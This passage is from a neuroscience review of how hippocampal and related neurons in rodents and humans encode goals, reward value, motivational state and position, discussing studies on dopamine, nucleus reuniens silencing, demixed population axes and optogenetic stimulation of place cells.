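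Many of these cells fired according to the distance to the sink as well as its direction. In 81 of the 142 cells, the firing carried enough information about both to work out where the sink was. A downstream region could therefore choose the better of two platforms, even when neither leads straight to the goal, by comparing how strongly the cells fire for each direction.

### New goals every day

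A mouse on a track or a rat on the honeycomb maze learns one goal at a time, but in *Flexible goal learning involves coordinated population activity*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave five rats two new goals each day. The rats searched a board full of food wells, much like the one Dupret and colleagues had used. They made 40 trips to find both hidden pellets, and their paths shortened mostly over the first ten. The researchers spread pellet dust over the whole board to mask the smell of the baited wells. Before and after training, the rats explored the board for about 25 minutes with no food on it. The researchers compared the cells' fields between these two periods, so neither seeing nor eating food could affect the result.

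The researchers recorded simultaneously from CA1 and the medial orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that researchers associate with expected outcomes and their value. They counted a cell as updated if it fired most at one of the previous day's goals before training and at one of the new goals afterward. This was true of 58 of 191 pyramidal cells (the main excitatory neurons) in CA1 and 93 of 229 in the orbitofrontal cortex. The orbitofrontal share was also higher when they compared the two regions session by session.

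The criterion was generous, since a cell qualified if the strongest part of its field shared just one 5 cm square with the area around either goal. This makes the 30% in CA1 hard to compare with the 13.7% to 19.4% on the virtual track. Comparing the two brain regions is safer because the strongest parts of the fields were about the same size in both. CA1 cells encoded place more precisely, while orbitofrontal cells more often followed the goals. This matches the clearer goal signal that Poucet and Hok describe in the prefrontal cortex.

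The two regions also carried different information. Li and colleagues trained a decoder to tell whether a rat was heading for the first goal, at the first goal, heading for the second goal, or at the second goal. The decoder did better with cells from both regions than with cells from either alone. More cells would improve any decoder, so the researchers kept the number fixed and replaced some CA1 cells with orbitofrontal ones. With 30% or 40% replaced, the decoder still beat one that used only CA1 cells. The slow rhythms of the two regions were more closely synchronized while the rats traveled than while they were at a goal, and the synchrony during travel increased with learning.

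So moving the goal changes activity well beyond the hippocampus. If an experimenter changed only the CA1 cells, the orbitofrontal cells might still represent the old goal, and the rat's behavior would depend on which region had more influence. Every goal gave food pellets, so the experiment can't show whether the orbitofrontal cells followed the location of the food or the value of being there.

### Reward and goals in the entorhinal cortex

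Some of the reward information in CA1 may come from the entorhinal cortex, which supplies much of the hippocampus's cortical input. Its medial part is best known for grid cells, which each fire at many locations arranged in a hexagonal pattern. In *Lateral entorhinal cortex subpopulations represent experiential epochs surrounding reward*, Issa, Radvansky and colleagues (2023) imaged the lateral and medial parts, along with CA1, in mice running a virtual track with an unmarked reward. In the lateral part, nearly half of the cells with spatial tuning fired most within 40 cm of the reward. The share was about chance level in the medial part and in between in CA1.

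After about 40 laps, the researchers moved the reward from 2.3 m to 1.5 m. More than half of the lateral entorhinal cells that had fired around the old location now fired around the new one. Cells that had fired before the old reward location were 2.7 times as likely as chance to fire before the new one, and cells that had fired after the old location were 2.4 times as likely as chance to fire after the new one. Another 13.7% of active lateral cells fired as the mouse received and drank the water, compared with 7.1% in CA1 and 3.1% in the medial entorhinal cortex. When the researchers used light to suppress the lateral entorhinal cortex, the mice had trouble learning the new location.

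This looks more like a dedicated population than anything in CA1, where Issa and colleagues found that some cells kept their roles and others did not. Specialized reward cells may therefore exist one step before the hippocampus and drive whichever CA1 cells are available that day. But the comparison covers only a move within a session, and distinguishing the two accounts of CA1 requires data on changes over days. Behavior is again a possible confound, because the lateral cells that fire before a reward tended to switch on together at about the moment the mouse slowed down on that lap. They may signal the start of an approach rather than a distance.

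The evidence on the medial entorhinal cortex is less consistent. Issa and colleagues cite earlier work in which a rewarded location distorted the nearby fields of grid cells. But *Cortical dissociation of spatial reference frames during place navigation* found no clear bias toward the goal in medial entorhinal cells' firing locations or preferred directions.

A bias that lasts a fraction of a second could disappear in the average. About ten times a second, activity sweeps across the grid cells as if tracing a path outward from the animal, normally alternating between left and right. In a 2026 *Science* study, May-Britt Moser, Edvard Moser and colleagues had rats chase food hanging from a string. The sweeps narrowed and pointed at the food even when the rat could not reach it, according to The Transmitter's *new findings begin to resolve theta sweep debate*. When a rat lost sight of the food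 and then found it again, the sweeps turned toward the food's new position before the rat turned its head, according to Norwegian SciTech News' *The Brain’s Searchlight*.

The rat both wanted the food on the string and was looking at it, so the sweeps may follow attention rather than the goal. The researchers therefore also watched rats back out of a narrow dead end, with nothing in view to attract them. *Brain “GPS” cells determine where to go in rats*, a summary from the European Animal Research Association, reports the same pattern of sweeps there. The hippocampus has its own sweeps, which *Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation* examines on the honeycomb maze, where the rat has to remember the goal. These sweeps pointed toward the goal whichever way the rat was facing.

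## Whether place cells track what a reward is worth or what the animal wants

To test whether place cells also respond to a reward's value, experimenters have to keep the reward in the same place and change how much of it there is, whether the animal still expects it, or how badly the animal needs it.

### One pellet, three pellets or none

Duvelle and colleagues changed the amount of food in their two-goal task. Six hungry rats could wait in either of two unmarked zones, each 20 cm wide, to release food elsewhere in a round arena. The arena was 76 cm across and had a white card on its wall. The rats searched the whole arena for the food, so the researchers could map place fields everywhere.

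After about six weeks of training, each recording day had four 16-minute sessions. In the first and third, both zones released one pellet. In the second, one zone released nothing (or, on other days, three pellets), and in the fourth, the other zone's reward changed in the same way. Nothing signaled these changes, but the rats learned them from the food and spent more time in the richer zone. They moved at about the same speed, roughly 10 cm per second, while waiting in either zone, so a difference in movement could not have produced a false value signal.

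The researchers analyzed 104 place cells, 59 from CA1 and 45 from CA3. Of these cells' 134 fields, 56% lay closer to a goal than to one of two control zones, no more than expected by chance. But while the rats moved slowly or waited, cells without a field at a goal still fired more there than in the control zones. Their median rates were 0.33 and 0.22 spikes per second at the two goals, against 0.10 and 0.12 in the control zones. CA3 cells showed this difference too, and it disappeared when the rats ran through a goal zone without stopping.

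The cells did not distinguish the richer goal from the poorer one. Each cell's map in the first session correlated with its later maps at 0.69 on average, whether or not the amounts had changed. Firing rates at the two goals did not differ reliably, inside or outside the cells' fields. Individually, 25% of cells changed their rate at a goal at least once when its reward rose to three pellets, and 17.5% did so when it fell to none. Some of these changes would be expected by chance, because each cell was tested several times. With a 5% threshold, two tests would flag about 10% of cells and four would flag about 19%. None of the 29 cells with repeated recordings passed a stricter test, which required a change in the same direction in most of a cell's recordings.

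Duvelle and colleagues conclude from these results that the map is value-free. They suggest that the prefrontal cortex and the striatum could attach value to places, and they think the extra firing during the wait may confirm to the rat that it is at a goal, regardless of the goal's value.

The result is weaker for some kinds of value signal than for others. The comparison of extra firing at rich and poor goals used only 24 cells for one pellet against none and 19 for one against three. The researchers did not analyze replay, where other laboratories have found effects of reward size. Those effects appear while the animal is eating, however, and may be a response to the food rather than a prediction of it. Each zone was also the better one equally often, and during training the researchers had removed any side preference the rats showed. With no lasting difference between the zones, the experiment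 could not test whether fields drift toward better places over days.

The recordings also differed slightly at the zone that gave nothing. The cells' firing dropped less sharply after the two seconds were up, and the frequency of the theta rhythm, which accompanies movement, differed by 0.2 Hz. Both differences could have arisen simply because the dispenser made no sound on those trials and the rat next went to the other zone instead of searching for a pellet.

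Other experiments on amount and probability have given mixed results. Duvelle and colleagues cite one that varied the number of water drops at a location and also found no effect on place cells. In another, rats on a forked track chose between a small, certain reward and a larger one whose probability varied. Place cells fired more for the larger reward at its lowest probability, 12.5%, but only on trials when it was coming. If the cells tracked the expected payoff, they should have fired least at that probability. Duvelle and colleagues suggest that they fired more because the rats were pleasantly surprised.

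### When the reward stops coming

Taking the reward away altogether has a much larger effect. In *Reward expectation extinction restructures and degrades CA1 spatial maps*, Krishnan, Heer and colleagues (2022) trained mice to run along a two-meter virtual track for a drop of water at the end. On the test day, the mice ran for ten minutes with water and ten minutes without it, and then the water came back. The track looked the same throughout. For a few laps after the water stopped, the mice kept licking before reaching the reward site, which the researchers took as a sign that the mice still expected water.

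A decoder trained on CA1 activity from the first laps estimated the mouse's position on later ones. On a scale where 1 is a perfect fit, it scored 0.95 on the remaining laps with water and 0.90 on the laps without water while the mice were still licking. Once they stopped licking, it scored 0.65. So the map changed when the mice stopped expecting water, rather than when the water was removed. The errors grew along the whole track, even far from the reward. When the water returned, the score recovered only to 0.82.

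The researchers examined individual fields in the three mice with the most usable laps. Of 605 fields, 37% stayed in place after the mice stopped expecting water, 41% vanished and 22% moved. New fields replaced the lost ones, but they were less reliable from lap to lap, and the cells fired more often outside them. The crowding of fields near the reward disappeared, then returned when the water came back, though partly with different cells.

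A mouse that has given up on water may also stop paying attention to the track. To check this, the researchers examined laps on which the mice still slowed down toward the end, as they had when there was water. These made up 70% of the unrewarded laps. The decoder scored only 0.65 on those that came after the mice stopped licking, and 0.31 on laps without the slowing. Pupil size, which varies with arousal, gave similar results in five mice. Inattention therefore damages the map further but probably doesn't explain the whole change. Krishnan and colleagues acknowledge that the mice may have been less engaged in ways their measures could not detect.

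Krishnan and colleagues conclude that the hippocampus encodes the value of space, but their experiment supports a narrower claim. The mice learned that running to the end of the track no longer produced water. This changed what they believed, but the experiment did nothing to make water less desirable to them. The value of every position on the track fell in the broad sense that learning theorists use, but a map that recorded only whether water was available would also have changed. Krishnan and colleagues suggest a similar explanation themselves. The mice may have inferred that they were now in a different situation, and their place cells may have remapped as they do when an animal enters a different box.

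This also reduces the apparent conflict with Duvelle's result. Duvelle's rats lost the reward at one zone but could always get food from the other, so the arena still had food. Krishnan's mice lost the only reward on the track.

### Dopamine and the placement of fields

A change in expectation could reach the hippocampus through dopamine. Some dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area, in the midbrain, respond to rewards and to cues that predict them, and some of these send fibers to CA1. Krishnan and colleagues imaged the fibers and found seven, in six mice, that became steadily more active as the mouse approached the water. After the water stopped, this rise in activity shrank to 57% of its original size while the mice were still licking, and to 24% once they stopped licking.

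To test whether losing dopamine could cause the map changes, the researchers gave the midbrain dopamine neurons of six mice an artificial receptor that let a drug silence those neurons. With the neurons silenced and water still available, the place fields became less reliable and shifted more. The average reliability score fell from 0.48 to 0.41, a smaller drop than from 0.41 to 0.29 when the same mice stopped expecting water. The crowding near the reward seemed to shrink too, but the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.06). The drug also made the mice run almost 40% slower, but this probably explains only part of the effect, because control mice without the receptor also slowed down after the injection and their maps did not change in the same way.

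The mice kept licking as they approached the reward site while their dopamine neurons were silenced. Their maps became less stable, but the licking showed that they still expected water. Krishnan and colleagues suggest that another region holds the expectation and sends it separately to the dopamine neurons and to the circuits that control licking. If so, an experimenter could degrade the map in CA1 without changing the animal's belief that water is coming.

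In *Place field assembly distribution encodes preferred locations*, Mamad, Stumpp and colleagues (2017) asked whether dopamine also determines where place fields form. They first looked for a link between place fields and the rats' preferences. Twenty rats spent three days learning that food was in the southwest corner of a T-shaped maze. On the fourth day, the researchers put the rats in the opposite half of the apparatus, with food in both the southwest and northeast corners. A rat following the shape of the maze would now expect food in the northeast corner, while one following the signs on the surrounding curtains would expect it in the southwest. Ten rats favored the northeast corner and ten had no clear preference.

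Changing the maze caused global remapping, so the researchers could see where new fields formed. They summarized each rat's fields as a direction, with 0° for the southwest corner and 90° for the northeast. The average was 52° in the rats that preferred the northeast and 43° in the others, and across all 20 rats the direction had a correlation of about 0.9 with the strength of the preference. Since both corners held the same food, the direction of the fields reflected something the rats had learned and not the amount of food available.

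The correlation doesn't show whether the fields influenced the preference, the preference influenced the fields, or learning changed both. Mamad and colleagues therefore used light to suppress midbrain dopamine neurons in other rats whenever the animals were in one corner of a rectangular track. The rats began to avoid that corner. At the start, they passed through it 95 times for every 100 passes through the opposite corner, but after two sessions this fell to 74. Their fields also shifted away from it, from an average of 44° to 57°, while those of control rats stayed at about 45°.

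The researchers then did the reverse, stimulating the dopamine neurons at a chosen spot while rats chased pellets in an open arena. A day later, the centers of the place fields had moved by 7 cm on average, compared with 2.5 cm in control rats, and they had moved toward the stimulated spot. Stimulating only the dopamine fibers within CA1 with light also moved fields in this direction. This suggests that dopamine acts on the hippocampus itself, though each of these comparisons used fewer than 20 cells per group.

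So dopamine can direct where place fields settle, but it is less clear that the fields then guide the animal's behavior. The stimulation experiments did not test whether the rats came to prefer the stimulated spot. In the suppression experiment, dopamine neurons that project to other regions, including the striatum, could have caused the avoidance by themselves. Shifts in the fields were only weakly correlated with shifts in the rats' choices (r = −0.24).

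Dopamine is also unlikely to be the only signal involved. Krishnan and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on fibers from the locus coeruleus, a small brainstem region. Stimulating these fibers at a goal drew place fields toward it, and inhibiting them reduced the crowding around a new goal. The fibers were active at new goals but not at familiar ones, so they may help create the crowding but do little to maintain it. Dopamine also affects what the hippocampus replays during pauses. Kleinman and Foster found in *Spatial localization of hippocampal replay requires dopamine signaling* that where replay occurs on a track depends on dopamine.

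### Changing hunger and thirst

None of these experiments changed what the animal needed. Kennedy and Shapiro (2009) did in *Motivational states activate distinct hippocampal representations to guide goal-directed behaviors*, recording from the same hippocampal neurons when rats were hungry and when they were thirsty.

Their maze had a central arm that split into three, with a different-looking box at the end of each branch. One box contained food, one contained water and one was empty, and their positions changed from trial to trial. A hungry rat therefore had to look for the food box and a thirsty rat for the water box. In an earlier experiment on the same kind of maze, rats with damage to the hippocampus were much worse at choosing the box they needed.

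Moving the boxes made it possible to separate the effect of the rat's need from that of its path. *Motivational State Influences the Content of Hippocampal Sequences* (Carey, 2015) summarizes the results: 11% of the cells responded only to place, 24% to hunger or thirst, and 65% to some combination of the two. Some cells fired differently in the central arm depending on where the rat was about to go, and their firing there depended on the rat's need and the box it was seeking, not its route.

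When the same rats foraged at random, hunger and thirst made relatively little difference to the same neurons. This is the most informative comparison in the study, because the need was just as strong during foraging, but the rat didn't have to use it to choose between remembered options. More generally, *The relevance of context in memory tasks* reports that how much a task makes context matter influences how much the hippocampus remaps.

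A cell that fires when a rat is hungry could be part of what makes the rat seek food. Or it could respond to hunger as a feature of the situation, much as other cells respond to the color of the walls, and help the rat retrieve the right memory. The second interpretation fits the experiments better because it explains why the effect nearly disappears during foraging and why rats without a working hippocampus choose the wrong box. If it is right, the hippocampus has access to what the rat wants, but the wanting originates elsewhere. The cell's firing could also represent the goal of going to the food box. The maze can't separate this from hunger, because the hungry rats were the ones looking for food.

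Hunger might also influence the hippocampal system through the ventral subiculum. *Internal-state-dependent control of feeding behavior via hippocampal ghrelin signaling* reports that sensing ghrelin, a hormone linked to hunger, in this region alters how an animal behaves toward food. Nearly all the place-cell recordings come from the dorsal hippocampus, so they could have missed this.

### Replay that runs against the animal's needs

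Carey studied hunger and thirst in a simpler maze, where a left turn always led to food and a right turn to water. The rats went without food on some days and without water on others, and they mostly chose the side that had what they lacked. Carey also examined replay and found that activity during ripples before the day's task was related to the rat's need and its later choices. Carey proposed that the rats were retrieving past visits to plan for the outcome they wanted.

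The laboratory's later analysis of 19 sessions from four rats weakens that explanation. Replay shifted away from the outcome the rats needed, favoring the path to water on days when they were hungry and the path to food on days when they were thirsty. Before the task began, 13 of the 15 changes from one recorded day to another went in this direction. The shift was present before the rats ran the maze that day and did not reverse afterward, so the day's running can't have caused it.

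The map the rats used while running seems to have remained intact, since a decoder could tell left trials from right trials equally well on hungry and thirsty days. The rats' needs did affect which paths the hippocampus replayed. Hungry rats replayed the path to water more than the path to food, so someone who inferred a rat's goal from the path it replayed most would have been wrong.

### Differences between the tasks

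Much of the disagreement comes from using "value" for different things. Krishnan's experiment changed whether the mice believed water would come. Kennedy and Shapiro's changed what the rats were looking for. Duvelle's changed how much food a place gave while the rats stayed hungry, and it tests most directly whether place cells encode the size of a reward. Its negative result is compatible with the results of the other two experiments.

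Training may also matter. In Yaghoubi and colleagues' mouse experiment, the share of neurons tuned to reward fell as the animals gained experience, according to the abstract reproduced by Neuroscience News. Duvelle's rats had been doing the task for weeks, so a signal that is strong early in learning could have faded before the recordings began.

The results of Duvelle and Mamad are harder to reconcile. In both experiments, rats with access to two food sources came to prefer one of them. The fields lay toward the preferred side in Mamad's maze but not in Duvelle's arena, even though Duvelle's rats clearly preferred the richer zone. The difference may be that Mamad's rats had just entered a new maze, where every cell was forming a new field, whereas Duvelle's rats already had a stable map and their preferences reversed within the hour. It may also be that Mamad's rats ran along narrow corridors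 and ate at the corners, while Duvelle's crossed an open floor and ate wherever the food stopped rolling. Either could be enough to explain the conflicting results, but nobody has varied one while holding the other constant.

The evidence on need is also incomplete, because the studies of hunger and thirst switched rats from wanting one thing to wanting another, which also changed where they were heading. Feeding Duvelle's rats before half of the sessions would avoid this problem, and any consistent change in firing at the zones would be much harder to attribute to a belief about the food. The fed rats might stop visiting the zones, so the researchers would have to feed them just enough to dull their appetite and compare only visits on which they moved and waited in the same way.

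## Position and goal as separate patterns in the same cells

In Kennedy and Shapiro's maze, most of the hippocampal cells responded to some combination of place and the rat's need, a property neuroscientists call mixed selectivity. One such cell is hard to interpret alone, because a change in its firing could mean that the rat has moved or that it now needs something else. A brain region that receives input from many of these cells may still be able to tell place and need apart, because each can change the cells' firing in a different pattern.

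### An example with two cells

Suppose cell 1 fires 10 + 2p + g times a second and cell 2 fires 10 + 2p − g times a second, where p is the rat's position along a track and g is 1 when one well gives water and −1 when a different well does. If cell 1 fires 17 times a second, the rat could be at position 3 with g = 1 or at position 4 with g = −1. Cell 2's firing rate distinguishes these cases, because it is 15 in the first and 19 in the second.

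The sum of the two rates is 20 + 4p, which depends only on position. The difference is 2g, which depends only on the goal. Each of these weighted combinations is a population dimension. On a graph with one cell's rate on each axis, changing the position moves the point along one diagonal, and changing the goal moves it along the other, at a right angle (orthogonal) to the first.

| Change to the cells | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Sum | Difference | p | g |
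|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 15 | 32 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Add 2 to both | 19 | 17 | 36 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Add 2 to cell 1 alone | 19 | 15 | 34 | 4 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Subtract 2 from cell 1, add 2 to cell 2 | 15 | 17 | 32 | −2 | 3 | −1 |

Adding 2 to both cells changes p alone. Adding 2 to cell 1 alone changes both p and g, and gives g a value that neither arrangement of the water produces. An experimenter who stimulates a few place cells because of where they fire could therefore change the goal signal by accident.

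Two variables can be separable without being orthogonal. If cell 2 ignored the goal and fired at 10 + 2p, we could still read the position from cell 2 and the goal from the difference between the cells. But reading the goal and editing it would then require different combinations of the two cells. Raising cell 1 and lowering cell 2 would change the goal reading but also lower the position reading, so to change the goal alone, we would have to change only cell 1. When the two patterns are orthogonal, the same combination works for both reading and editing.

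The example also assumes that the effects of position and goal add together. Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020), in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, note that neurons in sensory, decision-making and motor areas almost always combine features in more complicated ways. A place cell might, for instance, fire 20% more under one goal arrangement, which adds many spikes in the middle of its field and none outside it. The pattern that signals the goal then changes as the rat runs, so an edit that works at one well might fail at the next.

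### Finding the patterns in recordings

Researchers don't know the formulas for hundreds of real cells in advance, so they have to estimate the patterns from the data. Ordinary principal component analysis finds the weighted combinations of cells that vary the most, regardless of what causes the variation, so a single combination can mix position with goal. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* (Kobak, Brendel and colleagues, 2016) describes a method that takes the causes into account.

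On a track, the simplest version of the method would average the activity at each position over all the goal arrangements, which leaves the effect of position, and average the activity under each arrangement over all positions, which leaves the effect of the goal. For each set of averages, it would then find the weighted combinations of the cells' full activity that reconstruct those averages with the smallest squared error. When reconstructing the goal averages, any variation due to position adds to the error, so the method favors weights that cancel position out, as subtraction does in the two-cell example.

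Kobak and colleagues tried this on 832 prefrontal neurons from monkeys comparing two vibrations on a fingertip. On average, the largest source of variation accounted for 55% of the variation in individual neurons, 76% in ordinary principal components and 98% in demixed components. Each neuron had its own mixture of signals about the vibration and the monkey's decision, so the neurons did not fall into separate groups for the two.

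The method can't separate variables in a single cell, and Kobak and colleagues needed at least about 100 neurons for satisfactory results. It also fails if two variables change the cells in the same pattern, because no weighted combination of the cells can then separate them.

### The same track with different goals

Researchers have known for decades that place cells can fire differently on the same stretch of a maze depending on where the rat came from or where it is going. *Temporal context and latent state inference in the hippocampal splitter signal* (Duvelle, Grieves and van der Meer, 2023) reports that these "splitter cells" typically make up 10% to 60% of the place cells active on the shared stretch. In many splitter-cell tasks, the rat takes a different route to each goal. Golipour, Mozaffarilegha and colleagues used a straight track to keep the route the same when the goals changed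 (*Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps*, 2026).

The track was two meters long and had ten identical wells, 20 cm apart. Three wells gave sweetened water, one at each end and one near the middle. On each trial, the rat ran from one end to the middle goal, on to the far end, and back the same way. A session had three blocks of 4 to 15 trials. The middle goal was the same in blocks 1 and 3 but different in block 2, so a signal that only drifted with time would differ most between blocks 1 and 3. At the start of a block, the new well already held water and lights came on under all ten wells. After that, the rat had to lick the correct well for about a second before water came. The room was nearly dark, and the rats went to the correct well 86% of the time.

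The researchers recorded 1,861 CA1 neurons from nine rats. Of the cells with clear spatial tuning, 58.9% kept their fields in all three blocks and 9.3% remapped globally when the middle goal changed. The other 31.8% were unstable even between the two blocks with the same goals. A decoder trained on all the blocks together estimated the rat's position with an average error of 12.6 cm, and decoders trained separately for each block did no better (12.7 cm). So most of the map stayed in place. On Sosa and colleagues' virtual track, by contrast, reward-relative cells were nearly as common as track-relative ones by the last move. This difference may be because only one of the three goals moved in the rat experiment, and by 60 cm at most.

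Many of the stable cells still responded to the change of goal, and 40.2% of them showed rate remapping. Among cells without clear spatial tuning, 32.0% also changed their firing rates.

### A separate axis for the goal

Demixed principal component analysis produced one goal axis, which accounted for 4.9% of the variance in CA1 activity, and two position axes, which together accounted for 40.1%. A signal can be readable even if it accounts for little of the variance. In the two-cell example, the difference between the cells gives the goal exactly, even if position causes most of the variation. In the recordings, a decoder could identify the goal arrangement from activity along the goal axis but did little better than chance along the position axes. Position was easy to decode from its own axes and much harder to decode from the goal axis.

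Along the goal axis, the distance between blocks 1 and 2 was about twice the distance between blocks 1 and 3. This comparison is partly circular, because the researchers chose the axis to separate block 2 from the other two. Better evidence comes from two results that don't depend on the axis. Firing patterns across the spatially tuned cells correlated at 0.77 between blocks with the same goals and 0.61 between blocks with different goals. A decoder applied directly to the cells' activity also separated goal from position.

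The near-right angle between the axes is what we would expect if position and goal affected the cells in unrelated ways, without any special mechanism to keep them apart. With one dimension per neuron, two random directions are almost always close to orthogonal. By Kobak and colleagues' formula, two random directions among 207 neurons, the average number per session, would usually be within about 8 degrees of a right angle. The preprint, *Locomotion-invariant prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned episode-specific hippocampal maps*, called the goal axis "orthogonal" to the position code, but the published paper calls it "largely orthogonal". The weaker wording matters for editing, because if the axes overlap even slightly, changing one variable would also change the other to some degree.

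The goal signal also lasted through pauses. The researchers trained another decoder on two-second samples of CA1 activity taken from anywhere in the session, during running or licking. It identified the goal arrangement 71.4% of the time. The rats waited at a different well in block 2, so some of this accuracy could have come from activity specific to that well. But accuracy was fairly stable along the whole track, which suggests that the decoder used more than the rat's position.

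In the last three seconds before the rat set off, CA1 cells often fired in rapid sequences that traced a path along the track. Before runs to the middle goal, these sequences mostly covered the stretch up to that goal. Their coverage dropped past the goal and shifted when the goal changed. Each sequence also carried a little information about the goal arrangement. The decoder was right for 60.4% of them, compared with 55.3% in a control analysis that divided single blocks into artificial ones.

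### Silencing the nucleus reuniens

The goal signal might come from outside the hippocampus. *A prefrontal-thalamo-hippocampal circuit for goal-directed spatial navigation* had traced route-dependent firing in CA1 to a pathway from the medial prefrontal cortex through the nucleus reuniens, a small relay in the thalamus. Golipour and colleagues recorded from both regions in other rats. With equal numbers of neurons, activity there separated the goal arrangements about as well as CA1 activity did, but it carried much less information about position.

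To test whether the CA1 signal depends on the nucleus reuniens, the researchers gave neurons there a light-sensitive protein that suppresses their firing. In four rats, they compared 10 sessions in which a laser flashed every five seconds with 14 without it. Using 150 CA1 neurons at a time, they could identify the goal arrangement 72.8% of the time without the laser and 65.6% of the time with it. The share of place cells whose firing rate depended on the goal fell from 39.1% to 29.6%.

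Position coding changed much less. The average error in decoding the rat's position rose from 10.9 to 11.9 cm, which was not significant, although a comparison of so few sessions could miss a small effect. The place cells' average firing rates and the amount of spatial information they carried also stayed about the same. If the goal decoder had only been detecting the well where the rat waited, silencing should have had little effect on its accuracy. The drop in accuracy is therefore further evidence of a goal signal separate from position.

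The firing sequences before each run changed too. With the laser on, they reached toward the middle goal less reliably, and the decoder's accuracy on them fell from 60.8% to 58.4%, which was not significantly above the control level of 55.9%. But the drop was small, and the lack of a significant difference from the control level in ten sessions doesn't show that the information was gone.

Silencing the nucleus reuniens with a laser left much of the goal signal intact. The decoder lost only about a third of its advantage over guessing, which would be right half the time. Some neurons in the nucleus may have stayed active, or CA1 may get the same information from elsewhere. In experiments reviewed by Duvelle and colleagues, inactivating CA3 or the medial prefrontal cortex also weakened the splitter signal in CA1. Erasing the goal signal would probably require interfering with several inputs.

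### What "goal state" means here

Golipour and colleagues use "goal state" to mean the set of wells that give water in the current block. This is a fact about the track, and a rat can be right or wrong about it. The rats wanted the same thing in every block, so the results do not show that CA1 keeps a rat's map separate from what it wants. The experiment is better described as separating two beliefs, one about where the rat is and one about where the water is.

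The goal axis might encode the location of the middle goal, or it might only label the situation, much as place cells distinguish one box from another. Each session had only two goal arrangements, which can't separate these possibilities because any two states can be placed on a line. With three middle goals, we could check whether the activity for the well between the other two also falls between theirs. It wouldn't have to if the axis is only a label. By contrast, *The orbitofrontal cortex forms a context-generalized spatial schema that preserves topology and distance* reports that activity in the orbitofrontal cortex preserves the order of the wells and the relative distances between them.

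The signal could also represent what the rat plans to do. When the water moves from well 4 to well 7, the rat changes both its belief about where the water is and its habit of stopping at well 4. In their review, Duvelle and colleagues list this kind of rule for action among the things that splitter cells might encode. However, the signal in the prefrontal cortex and the nucleus reuniens is unlikely to represent the rat's next stop, because Golipour and colleagues could not predict the next well from activity in either region at the start of a run. *The orbitofrontal cortex maps future navigational goals* reports an earlier experiment on the same kind of track, in which activity in the orbitofrontal cortex did distinguish the upcoming wells.

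A study in people, *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position and gaze* (Chericoni, Diao and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to separating what someone believes from what they are pursuing. The researchers recorded 726 hippocampal neurons while 21 patients used a joystick to chase prey across a screen. In many trials, the patient could chase either of two prey. The patient had to know where both were but was usually pursuing only one.

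About 30% of the neurons tracked the patient's own position on the screen, 26% tracked the prey the patient went on to catch, and 19% tracked the other prey. Many neurons tracked more than one of these, and the cells did not form a separate group for each. But across the population, the maps used mostly different dimensions. The ten dimensions that best described the map of the patient's own position captured 71% of its variance, but only 12% of the variance in the map of the caught prey.

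The maps for the two prey also overlapped little, scoring 0.13 on a scale where 0 means orthogonal and 1 means fully aligned. So the hippocampus represented a prey's location differently depending on whether the patient was going to catch it. Still, a linear rule could predict one map from the other with an R² of 0.85 on held-out data, so the two maps contained much the same spatial information in different dimensions. The difference between them could reflect the patient's goal, but people tend to look at what they are chasing, so it could also reflect attention.

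### Whether the rats use the goal signal

With the nucleus reuniens silenced, the rats went to the correct well 86.5% of the time, compared with 89.5% without silencing, and their running speed hardly changed. Neither difference was significant. The remaining goal signal may have been enough to guide the rats, or they may not have needed the signal in CA1 at all.

Results from rats with hippocampal damage support the second explanation. Golipour and colleagues cite earlier work in which such rats learned and performed tasks on the same track normally. The orbitofrontal map of the wells also survived this damage. Rats apparently need the orbitofrontal cortex for these tasks, so the information that guides their behavior may be there.

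But a rat that manages without a hippocampus may have learned to compensate for the loss. *Trajectory-modulated hippocampal neurons persist throughout memory-guided navigation* makes this point about a different maze task, citing an experiment in mice. The mice could not recall an old fear memory when researchers began silencing the hippocampus shortly before the test, but they could when the silencing began much earlier, presumably because other regions had taken over. The damage experiments therefore show that rats can do the task without a hippocampus, but a healthy rat might still use it.

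Golipour and colleagues suggest that the goal signal helps rats plan routes in more complex surroundings. To test this, they could silence the nucleus reuniens while rats run a maze they cannot solve without a hippocampus, and see whether the rats start heading for wells that no longer give water.

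## What animals do when their place cells are stimulated

Silencing the nucleus reuniens weakened the goal signal in CA1 but barely changed what the rats did, so it is still unclear whether animals act on what their place cells represent. Robinson, Descamps and colleagues (2020) tested this more directly in *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior* by making place cells in mice fire in the wrong place and watching what the mice did.

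### Switching on place cells at the wrong spot

The mice, with their heads fixed in place, ran along a two-meter virtual track lined with visual landmarks. The reward zone stretched from 160 cm to about 179 cm. To get sugar water, a thirsty mouse had to stay in the zone for three seconds and lick at least three times. If it licked more than ten times outside the zone or ran into the back wall, it failed the trial and spent at least ten seconds in front of a white screen. After about 17 training sessions, the mice succeeded on 61% of trials.

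The mice's CA1 neurons had been given two proteins, one for calcium imaging and one that made the cells fire under laser light. The researchers could therefore find where each cell fired and then activate chosen cells in the same session. They imaged about 600 neurons at a time, of which about 140 had place fields. In an average session, 49 of these place cells had fields covering most of the reward zone, and 44 had fields in a "start zone" between 21 and 49 cm.

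For ten minutes of each session, the laser stimulated one chosen group of cells for about a second whenever the mouse crossed the 105 cm mark, midway between the two zones. Many of the targeted cells did not respond reliably. When the researchers targeted reward-zone cells, about 15 responded, and those cells were less active than when the mouse ran through their place fields.

In 12 sessions with eight mice, stimulating the reward-zone cells made the mice lick more around the 105 cm mark, about half a meter too early. Licking rose more in sessions where more of the targeted cells responded. It did not rise when the researchers stimulated start-zone cells, or when they stimulated neurons without place fields, even though more of those neurons responded. The extra licking was therefore not a general reaction to the laser or to added activity in CA1.

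When the researchers stimulated the start-zone cells, the mice ran past the reward zone on more trials than with reward-zone stimulation, and they spent more time beyond the zone than they had before the stimulation. On other trials they stopped in the zone but failed to lick in time.

### A false position or a direct trigger

The mouse may have licked early because it believed it was in the reward zone. It was thirsty and had learned that licking there produces water. In that case, the stimulation changed its belief about its position but not its goal. Alternatively, the stimulated cells might trigger reward-seeking directly. Throughout training, they had fired just as the mouse slowed down and licked, so the neurons that receive their output could have come to trigger licking whenever those cells fire. The mouse would then lick without believing it was in any particular place.

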